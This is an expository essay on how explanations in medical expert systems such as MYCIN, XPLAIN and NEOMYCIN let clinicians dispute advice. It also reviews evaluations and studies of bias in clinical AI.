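Clancey distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that the rules depended on but did not state. Support is the justification for a rule, such as the chain from tetracycline to stained teeth. Structure is how the subject is organised, for example that bacterial meningitis is one kind of meningitis, or that a disease has common and unusual causes. Strategy is a plan for the order in which to pursue goals and ask questions.

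MYCIN's Rule 535 contains traces of all three. If five conditions hold, it finds some evidence for *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (.3) and *E. coli* (.2) as the cause of meningitis. The conditions look alike on the screen but serve different purposes.

| Condition | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The infection is meningitis | Makes the program settle the broad diagnosis first |
| There is only circumstantial evidence | Leaves cases with visible organisms to a companion rule, which gives alcoholism less weight |
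| The meningitis is bacterial | Makes the program settle the type before looking for the organism |
| The patient is older than 17 | Stops the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic |
| The patient is an alcoholic | Supplies the medical evidence |

Rule 535 fails at its fourth condition for a 16-year-old boy who drinks heavily. A doctor reading the rule could easily think that alcohol does not raise the risk of this infection at his age. But the condition expresses a social assumption that people so young are not alcoholics, which the doctor could refute for this patient with a single fact. Clancey notes that the link between age and alcoholism is not true by definition, and suggests that such links should carry a certainty factor.

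The fifth condition is medically justified because alcoholics tend to breathe in their own secretions, which lets bacteria from the mouth and throat into the lungs, and their defences against infection are weak. Clancey wrote a program that printed explanations like this for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules on bacterial meningitis. The program related each rule to a stage of infection: the organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms.

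The first and third conditions follow an unstated strategy of working from the general to the specific. Clancey and Letsinger, in *NEOMYCIN*, point out that MYCIN followed this order although it did not contain the fact that *Diplococcus* is a bacterium. MYCIN could not explain this strategy because it existed only in the order of the conditions.

Missing structure also caused words to change meaning. As the specialists added rules, "significant" came to cover both evidence of infection and cultures free of contamination. MYCIN still gave good advice, but a doctor who disputes whether an organism is significant first has to find out which meaning applies.

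MYCIN's WHY command could not recover these reasons and value judgements, since it could only display rules. In a consultation printed by Clancey, MYCIN asks whether a patient is a compromised host (someone with weakened defences). Typing WHY three times displays three rules: a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed, a patient who is not immunosuppressed is definitely not taking corticosteroids, and taking corticosteroids is evidence for *E. coli* and two other organisms.

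The doctor answers no, and MYCIN concludes, without asking about steroids, that the patient takes none. A doctor who had overlooked the patient's steroid tablets could catch the mistake by reading the second rule carefully. But none of the three displays explains that steroids matter because they weaken the immune system and let bacteria that normally live in the body cause an infection. If the screen showed this reason, the doctor might also think of other drugs that weaken the immune system.

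WHY could not explain the order of the questions either. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, the order in which people had entered them. In another consultation, it asked whether the patient lived in a crowded environment, and asked about burns six questions later. Clancey traces the first question to Rule 533 and the burns question to Rule 578. A doctor who took the order as a sign of medical importance would be misled.

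### XPLAIN: keeping the reasons used to write the program

William Swartout, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to save the reasons that usually get lost when someone turns medical knowledge into a program. His test case was a program that gave advice on digitalis. Gorry, whose essay had influenced MYCIN, had developed it there with two colleagues. Digitalis, a drug from the foxglove plant, strengthens and steadies the heartbeat. A helpful dose is close to a poisonous one, and patients differ widely in their sensitivity to the drug.

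In 1979 Swartout had medical students and fellows run the adviser and ask questions aloud as they occurred to them. They asked roughly three types of question, which Swartout (1981) describes in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*. Some were about method, such as how the program calculated its target for the amount of drug in the body. Others asked for a justification. One user asked why the program recommended a temporary reduction, and Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The rest were about what the program's terms meant. One user hesitated when the program asked whether the patient's kidney function was stable, because it was abnormal but not changing.

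The old adviser could answer only questions about method. When a user asked why it needed the calcium level, it listed its goals: it was beginning therapy, this required checking for sensitivities, and it was now checking for sensitivity due to calcium. A doctor could learn from this which step the program had reached, but not what calcium had to do with digitalis.

*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) describes a system that writes the advisory program and records how it did so. The system starts from two separate stores of knowledge. The domain model contains facts about causes. For example, raised calcium, low potassium and digitalis all increase the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm called ventricular fibrillation. The other store contains general principles of treatment. One principle is that if a finding in the patient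 and a higher dose of a drug can both cause the same dangerous change, the program should reduce the dose when the finding is present and otherwise leave it unchanged.

XPLAIN searches the causal model for everything that fits this principle, finds raised calcium and low potassium, and writes a separate part of the adviser for each. It also records how the facts matched the principle. If a doctor later questions why the adviser asks for the calcium level, XPLAIN uses this record to explain in English that raised calcium, like digitalis, makes the heart more prone to dangerous rhythms, so the adviser reduces the dose if calcium is high.

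This gives a doctor more to argue with. The doctor can dispute whether calcium has that effect, which is an assumption, or whether reducing the dose is the right response, which belongs to the procedure. Values are only partly visible. The model labels ventricular fibrillation as dangerous, and few doctors would object. But in one example the patient's calcium is 13, above a threshold of 11, and the adviser multiplies the dose by a constant:

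0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20

The old adviser used a threshold of 10 and a factor of 0.75. XPLAIN can display such numbers but not the reasons for them, because it only prompts the system's developer for any constants it needs. A smaller dose lowers the risk of poisoning but also weakens the treatment. Somebody weighed these effects against each other to arrive at 0.8, and the doctor cannot find out how.

Swartout gives another example of a value judgement that XPLAIN could not explain. At 11 p.m. the adviser might recommend no digitalis for three hours and then 0.25 mg, which would mean waking the patient at 2 a.m. Digitalis stays in the body for so long that a few hours make little difference, and most doctors would give the dose earlier and let the patient sleep. Swartout thought the system should indicate how much its recommendations mattered, but had not added this feature.

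Writing out the reasons exposed a mistake in the old program. It had treated myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, as one of the conditions that make a patient more sensitive to digitalis, and multiplied the dose by 0.67. When Swartout tried to derive this step from the principle about dangerous changes, myxedema did not fit. According to the medical literature, it slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body. The program should therefore have accounted for it when calculating how fast the patient excretes the drug. The old program's explanations had shown the factor of 0.67, but the reduction would have looked sensible to a doctor who read them.

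The person who found the error was building the system and had time to read the literature. It is unclear whether a doctor who received the advice would have found it. The 1979 trial used the old adviser, and the evidence for XPLAIN is a set of sample answers shown beside the old adviser's. Swartout had rebuilt major parts of the adviser but not all of it, and XPLAIN did not help the users who were unsure what a question meant.

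### Causes, and how many of them to show

A program that contains reasons must also select which ones to give, because a causal chain can go on almost without end. Clancey notes that the chain for tetracycline soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981), in *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems*, built a prototype that adjusted its explanations to the reader. They mention in a footnote that users seldom used MYCIN's multi-step version of WHY, because they had to specify the level of detail themselves.

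In the prototype, users rate their own expertise from 1 to 10. Every concept in the causal network has a complexity score and an importance score. By default, the program mentions concepts whose complexity lies between the user's rating and two points above it. It also mentions concepts outside this range if their importance is at least two points above the rating, and it always includes the two ends of the chain.

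Wallis and Shortliffe demonstrate this with the question of how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones. A user with a rating of 3 learns that the gland raises calcium in the blood, which causes the stones. A user with a rating of 6 gets a longer chain: the cells that break down bone become more active, more bone breaks down, and calcium rises in the blood and then in the urine. High blood calcium has a complexity of only 3, which would normally be too simple for this user, but the program includes it because its importance is 8.

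The shorter answer, given to the user with the lower rating, omits the weakest step, the link from calcium in the urine to calcium stones. This link has a certainty of only .5 in the network, but neither answer mentions certainty. Users could ask for more detail, but they would need some reason to suspect that the program had left out something worth disputing.

The prototype was more useful to a sceptic when it reasoned backwards from an effect to its cause. If an unborn child's red blood cells are breaking down, the level of a substance called bilirubin will almost certainly rise in the fluid around the child. A high reading is weaker evidence of the breakdown, because it can have other causes. The prototype's explanation listed two that the doctor could check for, an injury and an earlier sampling of the fluid, either of which could have let the mother's blood into the fluid.

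The strength of such an inference depends on how common the causes are. By Bayes' rule, the probability of one cause given the effect is

P(causeᵢ | effect) = P(effect | causeᵢ) P(causeᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ P(effect | causeⱼ) P(causeⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the possible causes. Say that in 1,000 pregnancies at one clinic, bilirubin is high because of the breakdown in 10 and because of the mother's blood in 5. A high reading then means breakdown with a probability of 10/15, or .67. At a clinic that samples the fluid more often, the mother's blood might account for 20 high readings, and the probability falls to 10/30, or .33. These figures are invented, but Wallis and Shortliffe make the general point that the frequencies vary with the place and with how doctors have selected the patients. Since such figures were rarely available, they preferred to get the strength of the backward rule directly from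 the specialist. A doctor elsewhere could thus object that the rule assumed the wrong mix of patients, but would find no frequencies in the system to correct.

The prototype let experts dispute causal assumptions but did little to help them dispute value judgements or the order of questions. Its importance scores measure how much a concept helps understanding, not how much harm a disease does. The prototype was purely a demonstration. It had no English interface, and the authors simplified the printed dialogues for illustration.

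### NEOMYCIN: stating the strategy separately

NEOMYCIN, which Clancey and Letsinger built from MYCIN's knowledge base, dealt mainly with the procedure. They took the diagnostic strategy out of the medical rules and wrote it as metarules, which are rules about what to do next. One metarule applies when two suspected diseases differ in some feature of their course, and it makes the system ask a question that separates the two. This metarule contains no medical terms and would work just as well for faults in a machine. Clancey and Letsinger put the medical facts in other parts of the system, including a hierarchy of diseases and a set of causal rules.

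*Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) describes a version with 74 metarules organised under 30 tasks. In its example, a 42-year-old woman has a headache, a stiff neck and nausea. The program asks how severe the headache is, and the doctor types WHY. It answers that it is trying to characterise the data it has just received and to develop the list of suspected diseases. Later it asks about fever because it is trying to decide whether she has an infection. It asks whether she has recently been in hospital because it is filling in her medical history with general questions.

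With answers like these, a doctor can object to the program's plan, perhaps because the program is exploring one disease in detail before it has considered enough others. A doctor using MYCIN had to infer the plan from the order of the conditions. NEOMYCIN's HOW command also listed what the program had done for a task, what it was doing and what it would do next, so the doctor could object to a step before it happened.

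The program still could not justify its metarules, explain their order, or explain why one had failed. Hasling and colleagues list all three as future work. These gaps matter for the kind of error that was hardest to find in MYCIN, a question the program never asked. The doctor could learn that the program had moved on to general questions, but not why it had stopped pursuing a particular disease.

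A better strategy does not correct the medical rules. In a sample case from Clancey and Letsinger, NEOMYCIN considers *Coccidioides* and asks whether the patient has ever been to an area where it is common. The answer is no, so two rules fail. During the outbreak in the Bay Area, a patient infected by windblown spores could also have truthfully answered no.

Of these programs, NEOMYCIN comes closest to a test of the new explanations with users, but Hasling and colleagues report the results in only one sentence. They write that trials showed people need to understand the medical concepts before they can appreciate explanations of strategy. They give no numbers and do not describe the participants. If the finding holds, it is a bigger problem for a teaching program than for one that advises doctors, who already know most of the concepts.

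### Where the knowledge runs out

Better reasons or a clearer strategy would not have helped the user who did not know what "stable" meant. Whitley (1990), in *Embedding expert systems in semi-formal domains*, addressed this problem in subjects where experts rely partly on experience and on words that people interpret differently. Whitley's solution was PESYS, a shell, which is an expert system without rules that others can fill with knowledge. PESYS was meant to help users examine the boundaries of the knowledge base, so that they would notice when a case lay outside them and use their own judgement.

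PESYS users can answer a question with yes, no or unknown, ask for the question's justification, or call up extra text on how to interpret it. Longer background is in linked documents, which users can read in any order and which can give more than one interpretation of a term. The system can also explain why a conclusion did not follow, and a "what-if" facility lets users change their answers and see the effect, much as MYCIN's CHANGE command did.

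These tools mainly let users dispute assumptions, especially the assumption that the user and the author of a rule mean the same thing by a word. The why-not answers let users dispute the procedure in a similar way. Value judgements could also go into the linked documents, but only if the author of the knowledge base recognised them as such and wrote them down. Whitley and others used the shell for applications that included estimating software development effort and helping people file tax returns, and the thesis illustrates the tools with case studies. Case studies can show how a tool helps with a particular confusion, but they are a poor guide to how often users would spot a question that did not fit their case.

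### Experts who cannot give reasons either

All this work assumes that a good adviser ought to have reasons available, but Clancey found that physicians asked to justify rules they believed and followed very often couldn't, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not describing steps they normally went through. The steps by which tetracycline stains teeth are the same for every child, so a specialist doesn't need to repeat them. An earlier version of the paper, *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981), called such rules "compiled", in the sense that someone could expand them again into their steps. The 1983 version describes them as patterns that leave out unnecessary steps, and adds that some experts may never have learned the causes behind them.

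A rule is not suspect just because it comes without reasons, and MYCIN solved cases well without them. The reasons people give can also be wrong. Medical students learned to think of bacteria as eating glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited this explanation, but the sign is still valid. A doctor who refutes the stated reason for a rule has therefore not necessarily shown that the rule is wrong.

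This is a good defence of compiled rules for routine cases, but a weaker one for cases where someone is likely to dispute the advice, because specialists do turn to causes when a case is strange. Clancey gives the example of a bacterium from the mouth that turns up in the heart. The specialist wonders how it got there and asks whether the patient has recently had dental work. Specialists also use causes to check that a finished diagnosis makes sense. A doctor can press a human consultant to reason about causes, even one who normally works from habit, but MYCIN had no causal knowledge to use.

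By 1993 Clancey no longer regarded a justification as an objective account of why a rule is true. People can offer any number of arguments for and against a rule as circumstances change, so a more useful record would describe what was wrong with the previous version and how people discovered the problem when using it. The expert's note on Rule 383 in the case of Albert Hall is close to what Clancey had in mind and would help the next person who wants to change the rule.

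Clancey also said that if the project had started with this view, he would have given MYCIN to medical students before building GUIDON, along with a few cases that it handled well. He would then have challenged them to find patients in the clinic on whom it failed and to explain why.

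## Bias in the rules and in those who judge them

Doctors often cannot agree on when MYCIN has failed, as the project's researchers learned from testing the quality of its advice three times. Clancey's challenge to find patients on whom it failed relies on such agreement. Anyone who suspects a system of bias has the same difficulty, because when the system and the expert disagree, either may be wrong, or both answers may be sensible.

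### Three tests of MYCIN's advice

Shortliffe ran the first test of MYCIN for his 1974 dissertation. Five Stanford specialists in infectious disease judged its advice on 15 cases and approved just under 75% of it. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter in the project's own account, describes this figure as encouraging but apparently too low for a truly expert program. Nobody knew what rating a human specialist would have received. The judges complained that they could not get a feel for the patients from a printout of MYCIN's questions, and they seemed to hold a computer to different and perhaps stricter standards than a colleague. They also worked where MYCIN was built, so they might have shared the habits built into it.

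For the second test, the project recruited ten judges, half of them from outside Stanford, paid them a small fee and gave them the patients' charts. MYCIN's rules had improved considerably since the first test, but approval was again about 75%. The judges still knew that the advice came from a program. One doubted that the computer had "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is" and thought that judging this required seeing the patient. If so, the same limitation applies to the judge and to any human consultant who has only the chart.

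In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) therefore hid the program's prescriptions among those of people. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from the records of a county hospital, including at least one case each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student each prescribed treatment from a written summary of each case. With the treatment the hospital had actually given, each case had ten prescriptions.

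Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. They saw the prescriptions in random order and a uniform format, and did not know that a program had taken part. They first wrote their own treatment for each case and then rated each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The table counts the first two ratings as approval.

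| Prescriber | Approvals (of 80) | Cases approved by most judges (of 10) | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN's 65% was the highest score of the ten prescribers. Its lead of two approvals over the best specialist means very little, especially with only ten cases, but the program clearly performed more like the specialists than like the student. The builders had originally wanted most experts to approve of MYCIN's advice in at least 90% of cases before doctors used it on patients, a standard that no human prescriber came close to meeting.

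Hiding the program's identity did not raise its score. Most judges approved of its treatment in seven cases out of ten, about the same as the 75% in the earlier tests. The comparison is rough because the earlier tests dealt with blood infections, but it provides no evidence that prejudice against computers had lowered MYCIN's scores much. The new design was useful mainly because it produced human scores to compare with MYCIN's.

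### When specialists reject each other's prescriptions

Reed Letsinger, then a graduate student on the project, went back to the 800 ratings to see how often the judges agreed. On average, two judges agreed 59% of the time on whether a prescription was acceptable. The judges approved just over half of all prescriptions, so they would have agreed about half the time by chance. They split more evenly than six to two on 53 of the 100 prescriptions.

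The judges also sometimes contradicted themselves. In 15 ratings, a judge did not accept a treatment identical to their own, and in 22, a judge rated identical treatments differently. *The Problem of Evaluation* suggests that the doses sometimes influenced the judges, who had been told to ignore them. But these 37 ratings, out of 800, are too few to explain such wide disagreement.

Letsinger looked for a pattern that might explain the disagreement among the judges. The disagreement was spread fairly evenly, so a few odd cases or one eccentric prescriber did not seem to have caused most of it. Differences in strictness did not seem to explain it either, since judges who were similarly strict did not agree noticeably more often (the correlation was 0.04). There were faint signs of rival schools of thought, but they were too weak to explain much. Most of the disagreement looked more like scatter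 than bias, which would have left a pattern.

On average, judges rejected 35% of MYCIN's prescriptions, although these never missed a treatable organism, and 44.5% of those by the Stanford specialists. One doctor's rejection of a prescription was therefore only weak evidence of a fault in the program. The objection would carry more weight if several specialists had reached it independently, or if the doctor could point to a fact that the program had not used.

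In all three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, it prescribed penicillin alone. Half of the judges wanted to add a second drug in the first case, and most chose two drugs in the other two. A doctor who saw only one of these cases would have seen an ordinary difference of opinion. Together, they suggest that MYCIN leaned towards narrow treatment, although with only three cases this could be a coincidence.

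The doctors at the county hospital leaned the other way, giving two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases. In six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. Yu and colleagues prefer narrow treatment because it limits side effects and further infections, but they concede that doctors can stop an unnecessary drug once the laboratory has identified the organism. If MYCIN did lean towards fewer drugs, that may therefore reflect a value judgement, like the one behind the tetracycline rule. A doctor who, unlike MYCIN's builders, fears a missed organism more than a side effect may call it a bias.

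The laboratory's final identification of the organism is useful for evaluating MYCIN's advice, but *The Problem of Evaluation* gives reasons for not relying on it in place of expert judges. MYCIN might recommend a treatment for the four most likely organisms, and the culture might then grow a fifth, so rare that no specialist would have expected it. Patients also sometimes die despite the best treatment or recover despite a poor one. The builders therefore counted MYCIN as correct if it agreed with the experts, which means that any mistake it shared with them counted as a success.

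### How a bias gets into the rules

A program and its judges can easily share a mistake, because the rules come from people with the same training as the judges. Silverman and Wenig (1993), in *Engineering expert critics for cooperative systems*, point out that the usual methods of collecting knowledge assume an unbiased specialist. The knowledge engineer, who interviews the specialist and writes the rules, may have the same biases as the specialist and so fail to notice them. The biases then stay in the knowledge base and cause trouble for years.

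Silverman and Wenig distinguish bias from missing knowledge by comparing the clues an expert should use for a task with those the expert does use. If the expert knows a clue and could use it but regularly overlooks it, that is a sign of bias. If the expert has never learned about the clue, the problem is missing knowledge. The difference matters because a reminder may be enough to correct a bias, while missing knowledge calls for teaching. Experts may also attend to irrelevant clues.

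Suppose a specialist has recently lost two burned patients to *Pseudomonas*. When the knowledge engineer asks how strongly a burn suggests this organism, the specialist remembers those deaths and says .8, although the hospital's records would support only .5. Psychologists call this availability, judging by the examples that come to mind most easily. The knowledge engineer learned about burns from the same specialist, so the number doesn't seem odd. The program then overrates *Pseudomonas* in every burned patient, and nothing in the rule shows the error.

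Silverman and Wenig propose a program that questions specialists as they supply their knowledge. TEIRESIAS similarly pointed out untypical rules, but their program would look for known errors of judgement. It needs a list of the clues that belong in a proper answer, and they base this list on what people in the field widely believe to be proper. The program could therefore catch one specialist's blind spot but would probably miss one that the whole profession shares. They warn that experts who skip some of the standard clues do not necessarily perform badly, so a departure from the list does not prove a bias. They describe the method as work in progress.

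A biased rule is easier to dispute if its author has left a note on where it came from. By 1978 some of MYCIN's rules included their author's name, a brief justification and references to the literature. One of them, Rule 280, deals with fungal meningitis in patients who have been to an area where *Coccidioides* is common. If the patient's race is "black asian indian" and some other conditions hold, there is evidence of .5 against a different fungus, *Cryptococcus*. According to the note, people with dark skin, especially Filipinos, Asians and Black people, are more susceptible to meningitis from *Coccidioides*.

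A doctor could object to this rule on the spot, because the note does not mention Indians by name and it is unclear whether the rule means American Indians or people from India. The doctor could also look up the cited 1976 paper. But nobody can tell from one patient whether .5 is too high. If it is, MYCIN will repeatedly underrate *Cryptococcus* in the same groups of patients.

### Whose questions the migraine program asked

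Bias can also enter through the choice of what a program asks and explains. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe studied this as a member of a team that built a migraine program for patients, not professionals. *An intelligent interactive system for delivering individualized information to patients* (Buchanan, Moore and colleagues, 1995), which Forsythe co-wrote, describes how the program worked. Before an appointment, it took the patient's history and printed a summary for the doctor. Afterwards, it explained the doctor's diagnosis and treatment to the patient.

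The designers began by assuming that patients knew rather little about their condition and mainly wanted textbook information about the physiology of migraine and the drugs for it. The neurologists they consulted agreed on both points.

The team then spent 70 hours watching consultations at seven sites around Pittsburgh. They observed 78 patients, of whom 29 had headaches, and interviewed 12 migraine sufferers outside the clinic. Both assumptions were wrong. The sufferers knew a great deal about migraine, but from experience rather than textbooks. They most urgently wanted to know whether they had something much worse, such as a stroke or a brain tumour. Questions about what a migraine is and how the drugs work, which the designers had expected to matter most, ranked last.

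Patients often did not mention this fear to their doctors, so the doctors had little chance to learn of it. Fieldwork exposed a bias that the neurologists had confirmed, and the team corrected it by changing the program to give every user information about the fear, whether or not they asked.

The Ferguson Report's *Necessary Reading*, a newsletter article about Forsythe's collected writings, quotes her as saying that the builders of a migraine program systematically excluded the possibility that domestic violence lay behind many of the women's migraines, although the interviews suggested that it did. One of the program's screens lists twelve possible triggers in the patient's surroundings, including bright light, smoke, noise, stuffy rooms and tight clothing "such as a hat or necktie", but nothing that another person might do. The program could record emotional stress as a trigger, and did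 so in a sample summary, but without giving the cause of the stress.

A dozen interviews cannot establish how often violence contributes to migraine, and the quotation gives no figures. But the objection to the program does not depend on a figure, because a program that includes no questions about violence cannot produce evidence that violence matters. Its records will therefore appear to confirm the designers' choice to leave violence out.

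The team's make-up may explain part of the omission. According to Forsythe, the team included two physicians from the migraine clinic but no nurses, although the nurses saw more of the patients and had more experience teaching them. Four members who were not physicians had migraines. In private they told Forsythe about the pain and fear, and about how little medicine had helped. In meetings they spoke only in their professional roles and never contradicted the physicians, neither of whom had migraines.

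The program's explanations of a diagnosis were also biased. One explanation plan printed by Buchanan and colleagues describes the typical symptoms of migraine, lists those the patient has reported, and adds that migraine is often hereditary, but it has no step for symptoms that do not fit. One goal the designers could set for an explanation was to "make the hearer believe that the diagnosis is migraine". If the doctor had got the diagnosis wrong, the patient would have received a one-sided case for it.

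Professionals would have been better able than patients to dispute the program's medical statements, and they would have known which symptoms were evidence against migraine. Their training would have helped them much less to notice questions the program did not ask. The neurologists were sure they knew what patients wanted to hear, and they received the program's summary before each appointment. A neurologist who read in the summary that stress triggered the headaches would have had to think of violence unprompted, just as MYCIN's user had to think of the skin sores.

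### Clinicians and a model that judged by age

Race at least appears in Rule 280 in words a doctor can read. Many newer diagnostic systems learn from thousands of examples, so nobody writes their rules, and a bias may exist only as a statistical pattern. Regulators have asked developers to make these systems' reasoning as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised experiment in *JAMA* that tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a bias.

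The participants were 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treated hospital patients in 13 US states. In an online survey, each read up to nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with test results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They judged the first two cases without help, the next six with a model's assessment, and the last with the opinion of an imaginary colleague. The researchers had deliberately biased the model in three of the six cases where it was used.

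One of the biased models gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or older. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see the models' assessments with explanations in the form of heatmaps, which are coloured overlays marking the parts of an X-ray that a model relied on most. The heatmap for the age-biased model highlighted features outside the lungs, such as bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

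| Condition | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The figures are changes from the clinicians' 73% accuracy without a model. With a biased model and no explanation, accuracy fell to about 62%, or roughly one more mistake in every nine diagnoses. The Hospitalist, a medical newspaper, reports that most of the loss was in specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed a disease the patient did not have. Jabbour told the interviewer that the team had considered the heatmaps obvious and expected clinicians to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly.

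The explanations recovered 2.3 points of the loss, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The interval includes both slight harm and a gain large enough to reverse more than half of the loss. It is fair to conclude that the heatmaps did not reliably protect clinicians. On average, clinicians still got most of the diagnoses right with a biased model, which does not support the claim in the university's summary that clinicians "aren't able to catch" bad advice from an AI.

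To benefit from a heatmap, a clinician had to notice that the bright areas lay on the bones, understand that the model had used the bones, and realise that they were irrelevant to pneumonia. Even then, the heatmap contained no mention of age. A rule in MYCIN's style would have stated that a patient of 80 or more probably has pneumonia, and some clinicians might have disputed that at once. Others might have accepted it, because pneumonia is more common in old age and the rule only exaggerates the connection. The experiment did not test explanations in words.

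The study also gave clinicians very little chance to discover the bias from experience. They saw three cases with a biased model among three with a sound one, which is hardly enough to reveal a pattern. The researchers also note that an online survey differs from work on a ward, that the participants were younger than the average clinician, and that specialists such as radiologists might have understood the heatmaps better. But these clinicians do decide on treatment, so they are a reasonable group for testing whether the explanations work for those who have to act on the advice.

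### Warnings, and biases that people keep

If explanations do not protect people reliably, a simple warning might. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested this in three experiments. Participants classified images of tissue as diseased or healthy according to whether dark or light cells predominated. Most of them classified 60 images with suggestions from an AI and then 25 images alone. The AI's mistakes always went in the same direction for each participant, with healthy tissue labelled diseased for some and diseased tissue labelled healthy for others.

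The disease, the images and the AI were all fictitious, partly so that prior knowledge could not affect the results. The participants were therefore not acting as domain experts, whatever their occupations. The experiments test how people respond to biased advice when they can check it only against the instructions.

In the first experiment, one group read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, a second group read that it was right 80% of the time, and a third group read nothing about its accuracy. The first two statements mean the same thing, but people who read about the 20% error rate followed fewer of the wrong suggestions. They also picked up less of the AI's bias, which the researchers measured with the 25 images that people classified alone. The groups were fairly small, with 52 to 64 people each, and earlier studies by Kim and Song had found no difference between the two wordings.

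In a second experiment with 198 participants, a more general warning that AI can make mistakes and be biased also reduced the bias that people picked up. The third experiment added a group of 78 who read the warning but worked without the AI throughout. Although the warning gave some protection, people who had the AI's help made more mistakes than this group, so leaving out the biased AI would have been better for this task than adding a warning.

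The last 25 images matter most for the ability to dispute advice. Vicente and Matute had already found in 2023 that people kept making a biased AI's mistakes after its help was removed, although the task was easy enough to do well without it. They also cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues (2024), in which a group of clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues thought that the clinicians had intuitively guessed the model's criteria. The case study covers only one group, and learning from a model is not harmful in itself, but it suggests that professionals can also pick up a system's way of making decisions.

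An expert who has absorbed a system's bias can no longer use personal judgement as an independent check on it. The bias could also spread if the same expert later evaluates the system or supplies rules for its next version, because it will then look like professional consensus. Even the judges in the third MYCIN test may not have been fully independent. They were told to write down their own treatment before turning the page to the ten prescriptions, but nobody could make them do so. They later scored better by one another's standards than most of the Stanford prescribers had, and *The Problem of Evaluation* suggests that the list may have jogged their memories.

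### One patient or several hundred

A single consultation can expose a bias if the system shows a reason that an expert recognises as bad. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted which intensive-care patients would die. Researchers who examined the model found that a visit from a priest was among its strong predictors of imminent death. That link may well have been accurate in the hospital that supplied the data, but the model could go wrong if the pattern of religious visits changed. A doctor who sees the priest's visit listed as a reason can object on the basis of that one patient.

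A doctor could also test a suspicion of racial bias by using MYCIN's CHANGE command to enter a different race for the same patient. A change in the list of organisms would not prove bias, because some diseases affect some groups more often, so the doctor would still have to decide whether race should have made a difference. An unchanged list would show only that race did not matter for this patient.

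Other biases cannot be detected from a single case. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* reports an analysis by Glocker and colleagues of models that read chest X-rays. Each model's score was the rate at which it detected a condition minus the rate at which it raised false alarms. For fluid around the lungs, the score was about 11% lower for Black patients than the average across groups. Each missed diagnosis would have looked like an ordinary mistake. Such a gap can exist even when a model's overall results are good. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a model with radiologists on 666 cases. The model was at least as accurate as the radiologists for the three conditions tested, but its rate of missed disease varied more between patient groups than theirs did.

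The number of cases needed to find a bias can be surprisingly high. Suppose that a system misses a disease in 10% of the men who have it and 20% of the women. For a four-in-five chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% level of significance, the standard approximation gives the number of patients needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196

That is nearly 400 patients with the disease, and the system would have to examine many more to find them. Someone also has to confirm the diagnosis by other means. If a doctor only counts disagreements with the system, a consistent pattern may reveal the doctor's bias rather than the system's.

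Few doctors will see that many patients with one disease, so they must get the evidence from people who hold more records. *From Algorithm to Bedside* lists seven questions for clinicians to ask before they trust an AI tool. One is whether the developers studied patients like the clinician's own, including how well the tool performed in different subgroups. A hospital that used MYCIN could have applied the same question by comparing a year of its own laboratory's results with Stanford's table of drug responses, to find out whether gentamicin still worked as well as MYCIN's advice implied.

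## Technicians repairing equipment under an expert system's direction

An expert system's advice is easier to test in repair work than in medicine. A machine usually either runs again after a repair or does not, while specialists may disagree about a prescription even after the patient has recovered. A technician can also check the advice by opening the machine, measuring a voltage or swapping a part. If domain experts can catch an expert system's mistakes at all, repair work looks like a good place to do it.

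Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied technicians who diagnosed faults with an expert system. As in a MYCIN consultation, the technician supplied the facts and the program worked out the diagnosis. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) sum up the result in *Behind Human Error*, calling this way of working very brittle. They mean that it breaks down easily when something complicates the case, such as an unfamiliar situation, a special local condition, a slip in following an instruction or a bug in the program.

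To get past any of these, someone has to notice that the session has gone wrong and correct it. The program cannot easily do this when the gap is in its own knowledge. The technician could, but has no part in the reasoning. Woods and colleagues describe a design in which people who think about the fault for themselves do so separately from the dialogue, which gives them no way to contribute their ideas.

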